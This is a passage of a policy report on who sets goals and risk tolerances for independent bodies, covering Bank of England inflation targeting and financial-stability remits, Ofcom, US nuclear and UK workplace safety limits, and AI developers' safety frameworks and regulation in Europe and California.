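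*Does Inflation Targeting Make a Difference?*, by Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel, used more data and a stricter comparison. It found that targets helped countries achieve lower inflation in the long run and react less to oil prices and exchange rates. But it also found that the fall in inflation and its volatility was part of a worldwide trend in the 1990s, and that countries with targets did no better than Germany or the United States. The central banks of those two countries were independent and had earned a reputation for controlling inflation without a target set by the government. A published target is therefore not necessary for low inflation, though it may help a country with a bad record catch up.

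Doubts have persisted. A more recent review, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, concludes that the credit given to inflation targeting for its part in low inflation "has run ahead of the evidence", and returns to Ball and Sheridan's explanation.

These comparisons test whether having an inflation target matters, but not whether it matters who sets it. *Central Bank Independence Revisited* (2016), by Ed Balls, James Howat and Anna Stansbury, addresses that second question. It separates operational independence from political independence, which includes freedom from ministers' influence over goals and appointments, and argues that central banks could give up some political independence without harming the operational independence on which their performance depends. Balls was defending a scheme he had helped to design as an adviser to Gordon Brown on the 1997 reform,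 but New Zealand's record is consistent with his view. McDermott and Williams note that one 2014 study ranked its central bank third in the world for transparency but much lower for independence, and the bank had kept inflation low for most of the period since 1991.

### Separating the target from everything else

Britain had an inflation target for more than four years before it had an independent central bank, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the two reforms. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Noakes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords committee that studied the Bank of England, told the House in 2024 that inflation was already at target when the Bank became independent in 1997. Independence therefore cannot explain the earlier fall in inflation. The target, the recession of the early 1990s and lower inflation abroad may each have contributed.

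There is better evidence that independence changed people's expectations of inflation. Investors can buy ordinary government bonds or index-linked ones, whose payments rise with prices. If ordinary bonds yield 7 per cent and index-linked bonds 3.5 per cent, the gap of 3.5 percentage points reflects the inflation investors expect, plus some compensation for risk. In Britain, this gap narrowed after Brown announced the Bank of England's independence on 6 May 1997. The election result was already known, and the small rise in interest rates that day should have had little effect on inflation ten or twenty years later. The most likely explanation is that investors now trusted the Bank to keep inflation low long after the next election.

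In a broader test in 2010, Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson examined whether surprises in economic news, such as an unexpected employment figure, changed the inflation that bond prices implied many years ahead. If investors trust a central bank to bring inflation back to a known rate, this month's news should not change the inflation they expect in ten years' time. In Britain, news did affect these long-run expectations before 1997, when there was a target but ministers set interest rates. Afterwards the effect mostly disappeared. News also affected expectations in the United States, which then had an independent central bank but no official numerical target. These results suggest that a numerical target and independence work better together than either does alone, though a study of a handful of countries cannot rule out other causes.

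The best evidence on the effect of the target number itself comes from New Zealand. In 2002, a higher floor raised the midpoint of the target range from 1.5 to 2 per cent, while the Bank stayed as independent as before. McDermott and Williams cite research by the Bank which found that long-run inflation expectations rose immediately. A wider range had raised the midpoint by the same amount in 1996, but the rise in expectations that followed was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to have adjusted their expectations in response to at least one change in the agreement. For most of the period, however, they expected inflation near the top of the range rather than in the middle.

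Steady expectations can be valuable in a crisis. In 2008, oil prices pushed New Zealand's inflation well above the range, but the Bank still cut its interest rate by 5.75 percentage points in the year to June 2009, and long-term expectations stayed within the range. This only modestly supports the case for a target, because the Federal Reserve also cut deeply without a numerical target.

Many of the early successes also owed something to luck. In the Economic Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lord Macpherson, formerly the Treasury's most senior official, attributed the Bank of England's early record partly to globalisation and to China, whose cheap exports held down prices around the world. But he also credited the Bank with changing expectations. This division seems fair, because world trade helps to explain why inflation was low in so many countries, while Britain's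 long-term inflation expectations fell in May 1997 after a decision by the British government.

### The record since 2021 and the inquiry of 2026

The Treasury Committee puts average consumer price inflation at 2.5 per cent since the Bank of England's independence, compared with 7.3 per cent between 1967 and 1997. Prices double about every 10 years at the earlier rate and about every 28 at the later one. But the earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s and nearly five years in which Britain already had an inflation target, so comparing the two averages does not isolate the effect of either the target or independence.

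The later average also obscures the recent period, in which inflation has been above target for most of the past five years. The Bank's own forecasts put average inflation above 2 per cent in every year from 2021 to 2027, according to UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review*, which relays a report by City A.M. If inflation were equally likely to be above or below target each year, independently of other years, the chance of seven years in a row above target would be less than 1 per cent. Such a run is more likely than that because inflation carries over from year to year. Even so, a symmetric target should not produce misses on the same side for so long unless the shocks have been unusually one-sided or the committee has been slow to respond.

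There is evidence for both explanations. Castañeda and Romero point out that a year before inflation reached 11.1 per cent in 2022, the Bank's central forecast was that it would peak at 4 to 5 per cent. They think the Bank should have noticed that the money supply grew at an annualised rate of more than 19 per cent in the three months to June 2020. This growth was a warning, but money growth has often been a poor guide to inflation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices after the Bank made its forecast.

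The Bank cannot take full credit for the fall in inflation if energy prices excuse it for much of the rise. In *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026), Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, describes a rapid drop from the October 2022 peak to close to 2 per cent by the autumn of 2024, and attributes much of it to the unwinding of earlier shocks.

Castañeda and Romero also ask who is responsible when a forecast is so wrong. New Zealand originally held one named person responsible, but in Britain nine people share the decision. Andrew Bailey was Governor throughout the inflation surge and still held the post in late 2026.

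The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry on 24 September 2026 and set a deadline of 6 November for evidence. It asked whether independence had improved price stability, inflation expectations, the credibility of economic policy and people's economic well-being. It also asked whether the Bank had gone beyond its remit, and whether government or Parliament had undermined its independence.

The state of the economy made the inquiry somewhat more urgent. LBC's *Inflation peak will be lower if energy prices stay at recent levels* reports that the Bank raised interest rates in November and forecast that inflation would peak at around 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. Later that month, Bailey told the committee that the peak would be lower if recent falls in energy prices lasted, and that further rate rises were more likely than not if they didn't.

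In evidence published in December, the Bank argued that independence protects it from short-term political pressure, so it can take difficult decisions in the long-term public interest. This is the time-inconsistency argument. According to ABC Money, the Bank accepted that inflation had been well above target for much of the past five years. It said that the framework had worked well in the calm decade before the financial crisis, and that its designers had been responding to much harsher conditions. It also noted that almost all advanced economies had adopted some form of central bank independence by 2020. However, wide adoption is weak evidence of success, because governments copy one another and inflation was falling worldwide when many of them made the change.

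The Bank told MPs that British ministers have somewhat more discretion over appointments to the rate-setting committee than is usual in major advanced economies. The Financial Times' *BoE needs a broader range of experience on rate-setting panel, say economists* (2026) reports calls in other submissions to overhaul the committee. Because the remit leaves so much to the committee's judgement, appointments could affect policy as much as the remit's wording does.

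Positive Money, a group that campaigns to change the monetary system, made a harsher criticism. In its *Treasury Committee launches inquiry into Bank of England* (2026), co-executive director Sara Hall says that monetary policy could not stimulate demand in the 2010s without greatly increasing wealth inequality, and that the Bank's tools proved "impotent" against inflation after the pandemic. Her first complaint is mainly about quantitative easing, in which the Bank buys government bonds and so raises the price of assets that richer people tend to own. Hitting the inflation target would not answer this complaint, because the target does not cover who gains from the Bank's methods. Her second complaint goes too far, because although higher interest rates cannot increase the supply of gas, they can reduce demand and discourage firms and workers from passing higher energy costs on.

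Defenders of independence ask what ministers would have done instead. At a UK parliamentary hearing, the economist David Aikman invited members to imagine the Treasury in charge of monetary policy during the bond purchases of 2020 or the Bank of England's intervention in the bond market in September 2022. This can't be tested, but a government borrowing heavily in 2020 would have had an obvious interest in keeping its borrowing costs low. At the same hearing, Jagjit Chadha specifically defended independence "in pursuit of an inflation target set by the Government".

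Bailey has defended independence on similar grounds. LBC's *Central banks face ‘serious challenge’ from populism, says Bank of England boss* reports a speech in which he said that the Bank's legitimacy comes from a delegation by Parliament and that central banks cannot take it for granted. Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, has attacked the losses taxpayers bear on the Bank's bond sales and wants to change how the Bank operates, but it has promised to keep the Bank independent. The political argument in Britain is thus more about how the Bank uses its tools than about whether ministers should take them back.

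The Bank also opposed changing the 2 per cent target. It is considering publishing a strategy that explains how it responds to shocks and missed targets, according to UA.News. If it did so before the next large shock, MPs could judge the committee on whether its decisions followed the strategy, as well as on the inflation figures.

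## Setting a goal when there is no agreed measure of success

John Healey wrote two letters to the Bank of England on 28 October 2026. In one he told the Monetary Policy Committee to keep inflation at 2 per cent. The other was for the Financial Policy Committee, which guards Britain against financial crises. He could not give that committee a comparable target, because no official statistic measures how close a country has come to a crisis.

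The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for weaknesses that could spread through the whole financial system, and it can direct the regulators that supervise individual firms. Under the Bank of England Act, as amended after the 2007–09 financial crisis, its members are the Governor, four Deputy Governors, one Bank executive chosen by the Governor, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, five people chosen by the Chancellor, and a Treasury representative.

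### Why a quiet decade proves little

Suppose a careful committee keeps the chance of a crisis at 1 per cent a year and a careless one lets it rise to 4 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without a crisis is then 90 per cent under the careful committee and 66 per cent under the careless one, so ten quiet years are only about 1.4 times as likely under the careful committee. A run without a crisis would have to last almost a century to be 20 times as likely under the careful committee.

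Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the committee, made a similar point in a personal capacity in *Central Bank Independence* (Wilkins, 2026). She calls the objectives of financial stability "multiple and probabilistic" and notes that success often depends on what would have happened otherwise. She also warns that losses can surface years after the weakness that caused them. A regulator is then tempted to go easy on a troubled bank and leave the consequences to a successor.

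The committee also has trouble learning from its mistakes. When the Monetary Policy Committee misjudges interest rates, the error eventually shows up in wages and prices. Paul Tucker, the former Deputy Governor, argues in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes* (2016) that a stability committee does not yet know which figures would reveal its errors. He thinks it can't even be sure whether its decisions will raise or lower lending in the short run. If it makes banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, investors may lend less because they conclude that it has seen a hidden danger. But if they were already worried, they may lend more because they are relieved that somebody has acted.

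### Recommendations and a duty to reply

The committee's remit is based on two sections of the Act. Under section 9D, the Treasury must specify the government's economic policy at least once every calendar year. Under section 9E, it must make yearly recommendations about the committee's stability objective, and it can make others at any time.

The Treasury defines price stability for the Monetary Policy Committee, but it can only recommend how the Financial Policy Committee should understand financial stability, which is a vaguer objective. The Financial Policy Committee therefore has more say over what its objective means.

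The committee must answer every recommendation in writing, stating what it has done, what it intends to do, or why it does not intend to act. The Treasury must publish the recommendations and the reply and lay both before Parliament.

This duty applies whether or not success can be measured. The Financial Policy Committee replies every year, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong, whereas the Governor sends an open letter only after inflation has crossed a threshold. A drafter who has no numerical target can therefore still give outsiders a regular account to examine.

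However, the replies may not contain much disagreement. Rachel Reeves sent her recommendations on 26 November 2025, and Bailey (2025) replied on 19 December. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE response to HMT's remit and recommendations for 2025/26* (2026), the committee welcomed the recommendations and reported progress on its priorities, including cryptoassets and climate risk. The law firm's summary doesn't mention any recommendation that the committee refused. Outsiders can't tell whether the recommendations were sensible or officials settled any differences beforehand, which would be easy with a Treasury representative on the committee.

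The Treasury has since used the same method with another committee at the Bank. HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Market Infrastructure Committee* (2025) contains a letter from the Chancellor and one from the Governor.

### The letter of October 2026

In his letter, Healey restated the two objectives that the Act sets for the committee, in order of priority. The primary objective is to help the Bank protect and enhance financial stability. The secondary objective, to support the government's economic policy, is the same as the Monetary Policy Committee's. HM Treasury's *Remit and Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2013) gives the same ranking, so it has outlasted several changes of Chancellor.

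Healey also explained that the committee should maintain stability in order to prevent serious interruptions to payments, to the flow of money from savers to borrowers, and to insurance against risk. This is the most useful definition in the letter, because it lets people judge the committee by whether these services keep running. A bank failure doesn't count against the committee, provided that customers can still make payments and borrow elsewhere.

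The long list of risks covers geopolitical tension, private markets, the government bond market, and investment funds and other non-bank lenders. According to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), it also includes cyber attacks, dependence on a few outside suppliers, and climate change. The Chancellor asked the committee to consider frontier AI models, the most capable available, and "agentic" applications, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The request also covered how companies were paying for their investment in AI and how this affected credit markets.

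The passage on AI was more specific than the one a year earlier in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), where Reeves asked only about risks from the widespread adoption of new technologies, including AI. But the committee had probably influenced the new wording. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) shows that the committee had already judged in July that rapid advances in frontier AI were raising cyber and operational risks. When a minister lists risks that the experts have just identified, this gives them public support but little new direction.

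Healey gave more direction on bank capital and mortgages. He wanted the committee to deliver its planned capital reforms "as quickly as possible", and he expected further proposals for removing overlapping requirements. He also wanted it to try to improve access to home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability", and to consider whether its limits on mortgages that are large relative to income could better support this.

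These requests almost reverse the division of labour in monetary policy, where the Chancellor sets a precise goal and leaves interest rate decisions alone. In financial stability policy, the goal is vague and his most precise requests concern the committee's tools. The committee can refuse if it gives reasons, so it keeps its instrument independence in law. But a minister who cannot say how safe the system should be will find it easier to ask for looser mortgage rules, because voters notice the benefits at once.

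Reeves's 2025 remit states no tolerance for crises, and Legal 500's summary of Healey's letter mentions none. The closest equivalent in Reeves's remit is her request that the committee minimise, where possible, any material risk that the state would have to pay for a rescue, though the Chancellor would still decide whether to pay. "Where possible" could allow one rescue in ten years or one in a hundred.

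Parliament and the Treasury have limited how much growth the committee may give up for the sake of safety, but have not said how much risk it may accept. Under section 9C, the committee may not do anything that it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's ability to support growth. Both Chancellors also asked it to quantify the effects of proposed rules wherever practicable, including the costs to businesses.

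### Who decides how many crises are too many

In his slides *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) argues that an elected government should hand power to an insulated expert body only if the public broadly agrees on the purpose, politicians have trouble keeping a commitment, and the experts make no big choices about values or about who gains and loses. After public debate, the legislature should then set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. He argues that a specific objective also limits a minister's power to change policy through appointments. This matters for a committee on which the Chancellor chooses five members.

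Tucker thinks several regulators fail this test. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he complains that the objectives of the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau are too vague and conflicting for such an independent body. He accepts that the Securities and Exchange Commission should be closer to politicians because it trades off competing values, but he thinks this closeness makes it less able to protect financial stability.

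The words "protect and enhance the stability of the financial system" would not pass either, since almost any decision is compatible with them. Tucker's remedy is a standard of resilience, which states how severe a shock the system must be able to withstand. Officials need three things to set one:

1. Society's tolerance for crises.
2. A model of how losses spread through the financial system.
3. An estimate of how often shocks of different sizes occur.

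Specialists can study how losses spread and how often shocks occur. But Tucker insists that how much financial risk to tolerate depends on what people want, so elected politicians must choose the standard or at least approve it. He is more relaxed about central bankers choosing an inflation target, because most economists believe that higher inflation does not produce lasting growth. Nobody yet knows whether eliminating financial risk would make a country poorer, and that trade-off is a political decision.

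A Chancellor could set a different tolerance for each kind of crisis. To use invented figures, a breakdown of the payments system should happen no more than once in 200 years, while a severe shortage of credit might be acceptable once in 50. Britain would not be entirely free to choose, because a crisis in one country spreads to others, and Tucker wants governments to agree on a common minimum.

The bank capital benchmark shows what happens without a stated tolerance. In 2015 the committee decided that the banking system needed Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' money) equal to about 14 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee had looked for the level of capital that would maximise long-term growth. Choosing that level involves a judgement about risk as well as technical analysis.

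Suppose a crisis costs half a year's output, and one more percentage point of bank capital lowers the annual chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is 0.1 per cent of 50 per cent, or 0.05 per cent of output a year. If the extra capital makes loans more expensive and also costs 0.05 per cent of output a year, officials who want to maximise growth will see no reason to add it. Voters who especially fear crises might still want it, because the losses fall heavily on people who lose their jobs. The committee would have to choose between these views without guidance from the remit.

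In December 2025 the committee cut the benchmark to about 13 per cent, although the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) opens with the judgement that risks to financial stability had increased during the year. The committee explained that banks held less risky assets on average than in 2015, that some banks had become less important to the system, and that risk measurement had improved. These arguments are reasonable, and a lower requirement is compatible with higher risks if the old one was too strict.

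But Reeves had welcomed the capital review a week earlier and asked for a balance between resilience, growth and competitiveness. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had revised its estimate of the danger or was willing to accept more of it. With a published tolerance, the committee would have had to show that a capital requirement of 13 per cent kept the chance of a crisis within the limit.

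There are two practical answers to Tucker. Demekas (2019), in *Building an Effective Financial Stability Policy Framework*, accepts that systemic risk, the danger that the whole financial system breaks down, cannot be observed directly. He suggests that governments choose an imperfect measure and set a tolerance they admit is arbitrary. The Federal Reserve already does something like this in its stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a hypothetical recession. Under rules it adopted in 2013, unemployment in the harshest scenario rises by 3 to 5 percentage points or to at least 10 per cent, whichever is higher. If unemployment starts at 4 per cent, it must therefore rise by 6 points, to 10 per cent. If it starts at 8 per cent, it rises to between 11 and 13 per cent.

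The weakness of this approach is that a bank may pass a test based on a deep recession and still fail in a different kind of crisis, such as one caused by a cyber attack. Demekas warns that a stated standard could create a false sense of security. The Federal Reserve also wrote the scenario rules itself, so no elected politician chose the published number.

Demekas also suggests making the authority defend its decisions repeatedly in public, to a government, a parliament, an independent council or an international body. He calls this "discursive governance", a term from political science. Over time, the arguments should reveal how much risk people are willing to accept. He would use both approaches together until somebody finds a better measure.

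Britain already has part of this process. The Chancellor and the Governor meet to discuss the committee's assessment, and the Treasury publishes a record. But HM Treasury published its *Meeting minutes* (2026) for the 26 February meeting on 16 July, nearly five months later. By then the committee had published a new assessment, and the record of the old discussion was of little use to anyone who wanted to challenge it.

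Published reasons can therefore replace only part of a measurable goal. They can reveal that an authority has contradicted itself or ignored an obvious danger, but not whether it has chosen the right level of safety. They also work badly if the only person or group regularly questioning the authority wants cheaper mortgages and less bank capital. Tucker is right that an elected politician should approve the tolerance, but governments can't wait for a perfect measure before they ask for reasons, as Demekas rightly argues.

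### Britain's priorities for online safety

British ministers have also written to a technology regulator without giving it a measurable goal. Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees social media and other online services, and the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the technology secretary issue it a statement of strategic priorities. Peter Kyle published the first statement in 2025, with five priorities: safety by design, transparency and accountability, agile regulation, an inclusive and resilient online world, and technology and innovation.

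Ofcom must have regard to the statement. It has 40 days to explain in writing what it proposes to do, and must then review its progress every year. Ministers can normally amend the statement only after five years, unless there has been an election or a significant change of policy. Ofcom can therefore plan further ahead than the Financial Policy Committee and, unlike the committee, doesn't have to answer each priority separately or give reasons for declining one.

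"Safety by design" means that companies should build protections into their services from the start instead of adding them after people have been hurt. Ofcom can learn from this which methods the government prefers, but not how much less harm children should suffer, by what date, or what it should do if stronger protection discourages innovation. Kyle also left the priorities unranked, like the lesser aims in the monetary policy remit.

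Ofcom can easily count the investigations it opens and the fines it imposes, but these measure only its own activity. A survey could instead ask children whether they had recently seen material that encourages self-harm. That would be closer to what parents care about, although more children might report seeing such material at first as they learned to recognise it. A minister could still use the survey as one indicator if Ofcom also had to explain any change in the results.

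### American nuclear safety goals

Safety regulators in older industries have gone further and put numbers on the risk they tolerate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did so in August 1986 in its policy statement *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*. The statement's broad aim was that people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health.

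The commissioners turned "no significant additional risk" into two comparisons. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

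NRC staff have put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1 per cent of that is 1 in 2 million. They have put the risk of death from cancer at about 2 in 1,000, which gives a limit of 1 in 500,000. Nobody could check such figures by counting deaths near one plant. Even if 10,000 people lived within a mile and their risk of early death was exactly at the limit, there would be one such death every 200 years on average.

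Engineers therefore use a surrogate measure, a quantity they can assess in place of a goal nobody can observe directly. The NRC settled on two after 1986. One is the frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly, with a guideline of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The other is the frequency of a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years.

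| Health objective | Limit for one person, per year | Surrogate guideline | Highest chance of death, given the event, that still meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death within a mile | 1 in 2 million | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Fatal cancer within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

The right-hand column comes from dividing the limit by the guideline. If a large early release would kill fewer than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile, a plant that meets the guideline also meets the health objective for early deaths. Together, the two guidelines imply that no more than one in ten core-damage accidents should lead to a large early release, so the containment building and other barriers have to prevent such a release in the other nine.

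Engineers estimate the frequency of core damage by listing the sequences of failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once every 20 years, its backup generators fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore power in time in 1 of every 10 of those cases. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated frequency of core damage from this sequence of once every 200,000 years. Engineers then add the frequencies of all the sequences they have identified.

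Multiplying is safe only if the estimates account for failures with a shared cause. In 2011, after an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Engineers may also leave a sequence off the list.

Experience gives a rough check on calculated figures. Accidents have badly damaged the cores of at least five commercial power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate in the American guideline. The comparison is unfair to American plants, because it includes a Soviet design that the NRC would not have licensed and counts one tsunami three times, once for each reactor it damaged. But it is still a good reason to ask how uncertain any calculated figure is.

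The goals also leave out harms that people care about. Nobody died from acute radiation exposure at Fukushima, but the evacuation forced more than 150,000 people from their homes. A national disaster like that can still meet an objective that counts only deaths.

The goals also apply to each plant separately. A country with 100 reactors, all at the core-damage guideline, would have a 1 per cent chance of at least one core-damage accident each year and about a 33 per cent chance over 40 years. No one living near a plant would face a risk above the individual limit, but the public as a whole might reasonably object.

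Congress had required the NRC to provide "adequate protection" but let it set the numbers, so in this report's terms the NRC had considerable goal independence. Its commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, published their proposed goals for comment and tried them out for about two years before adopting the final version. The NRC kept the goals separate from its licensing rules, so a plant does not break the law simply because its estimated risk exceeds the goals.

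### British limits on risk at work

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets a ceiling and a floor for risk, with a duty to reduce risk in between. It first published this approach for nuclear power in 1988, after the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE say what level of risk was tolerable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE applied the approach to industry in general.

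HSE suggests that a worker should not normally face a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of others, it suggests a limit of 1 in 10,000. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups and does not usually press for further action.

Between these figures, an employer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts have interpreted this to mean the employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

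Suppose that 200 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 risk of being killed each year, which is within the limit. A new machine guard would halve the risk and last for 20 years, preventing 0.4 deaths on average. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. A guard costing £1 million would probably be compulsory, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, but one costing £20 million probably would not be.

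Most British employers are already well below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the duty to keep reducing risk affects them more than the limit does. Inspectors can also apply this duty to a new technology before anyone has calculated the exact probability of death. But "grossly disproportionate" has no fixed value, so two inspectors may disagree about whether a cost of three times the benefit is too high.

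The British and American figures measure different things, so although 1 in 10,000 is 200 times 1 in 2 million, Britain does not necessarily tolerate 200 times as much risk. HSE's figure is an outer limit on the total risk to a person, with a legal duty to do better, while the NRC's is a goal for an average person near one type of plant. HSE separately suggested that an accident capable of killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

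Like the NRC, HSE's specialists set these numbers largely by themselves. Parliament supplied the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, but it did not vote on the figures of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. HSE drew on the risks people already took in dangerous jobs and in daily life. This is sensible evidence, but people who need the wages may put up with a dangerous job without considering the risk acceptable.

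### Choosing between the models

| Model | Who set the standard | What it gives a drafter | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Policy Committee remit | Parliament ranked the objectives; the Chancellor recommends; the committee chooses the level of bank capital | A written answer to every recommendation, even in a year without a failure | How likely a crisis may be |
| Ofcom's strategic priorities | The technology secretary | Stable priorities and a yearly review | Which priority comes first, and how much less harm would be a success |
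| NRC safety goals | The commissioners, under a broad statute | A way to turn a promise to the public into something engineers can estimate | Evacuation, lost land and the combined risk from many plants |
| HSE risk limits | HSE, under a broad statute | A ceiling, a floor and a duty to keep improving in between | When a cost becomes grossly disproportionate |

The two models with numerical goals have the weakest link to elected politicians, while ministers sign the two without them. Political incentives probably explain this pattern. Tucker notes that legislators have an incentive to take credit and avoid blame. A minister who announces that one crisis in 50 years is acceptable will be blamed when a crisis comes.

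Experts can make the choice easier by giving the minister a few options, each with its estimated cost and the harm it would still allow. The minister would choose one and defend it in Parliament, and the experts would then choose the surrogate measure and publish how they derived it. Someone outside the body should check that derivation, as Caygill and Brash required for the Reserve Bank's second price index in 1990. Otherwise the body could make its task easier by choosing a less demanding surrogate, while the wording of the minister's goal stayed the same.

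## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable today

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They usually do this in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, test its models for them and respond. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, these companies have both goal and instrument independence, although they are private firms rather than public bodies.

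Many of these frameworks go back to an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 companies promised there to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would also define thresholds before the next summit. The closing statement of that next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds, so the companies' own thresholds remained the working ones.

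### Developers' thresholds

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. For example, a model might reach a threshold when it could give a beginner real help in making a dangerous virus. Such a threshold is a surrogate measure, like the frequency of core damage in a nuclear plant. But the American nuclear regulator had also stated the risk of death that it was trying to stay below. Most AI developers have no such goal, so outsiders cannot work out whether their thresholds are low enough.

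A full risk tolerance specifies how severe a harm is and how likely it is allowed to be. xAI's framework sets the severity at more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company says what chance of such an event it would accept. A threshold of 100 deaths is compatible with accepting a 1 in 10 chance each year of an attack that kills 100 people, which averages ten deaths a year, or a 1 in 100,000 chance, which averages one death every thousand years.

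In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

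Developers scored even lower for setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Developers did best at describing the harms they wanted to prevent, and Meta scored 75 per cent for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk. But no developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It gave no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory.

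The graders also checked whether each developer had sought outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Almost all scored zero, and Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for mentioning research and information from industry forums. This is a poor result, because both Seoul pledges had stressed input from a range of trusted actors.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. The graders work at SaferAI, which helped one of the developers, G42, write its framework, and G42 came third. They took their criteria from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They also graded only what the frameworks contain, so a developer that consulted people but didn't describe it there would still get a zero for consultation. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent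 and Meta 5. However, readers can easily check the absence of a stated probability in the documents themselves, and that finding doesn't depend on how the graders weighted their criteria.

Developers can also change their own limits. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft thresholds. xAI may have had good technical reasons, since early thresholds are often badly chosen. But a central bank that quietly dropped its inflation target after missing it would struggle to persuade people that the target had been badly chosen. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had graded the earlier version, so the scores they gave it don't describe Anthropic's present policy.

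Competition can weaken the limits without anyone rewriting them. OpenAI's framework and the Anthropic version in the study both let the company judge its safeguards partly by what rivals do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own release would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. That reasoning makes sense for one company, but small additions accumulate. If the annual chance of a disaster is 1 per cent and ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance doubles to 2 per cent, even though each developer can truthfully say it added little.

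### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which asks it to send its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The final code of July 2025 asks each company to define and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk. The company therefore proposes the goal as well as the means, and officials judge whether the proposal is good enough. This is a real check because the European Commission can demand information and impose fines. But if the AI Office rejects a company's criteria as too lax, it is setting a risk tolerance itself, without any elected politician having told it what the tolerance should be.

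California has a similar arrangement with less supervision. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Legislators defined a catastrophe as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but they let developers decide how high a risk of one is acceptable. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine encourages companies to keep their commitments, but it also encourages them to commit to less.

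In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 813, on "independent verification organisations", which are private auditors with recognised expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating them. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its independence from the companies it assesses and how it handles conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors that fall short.

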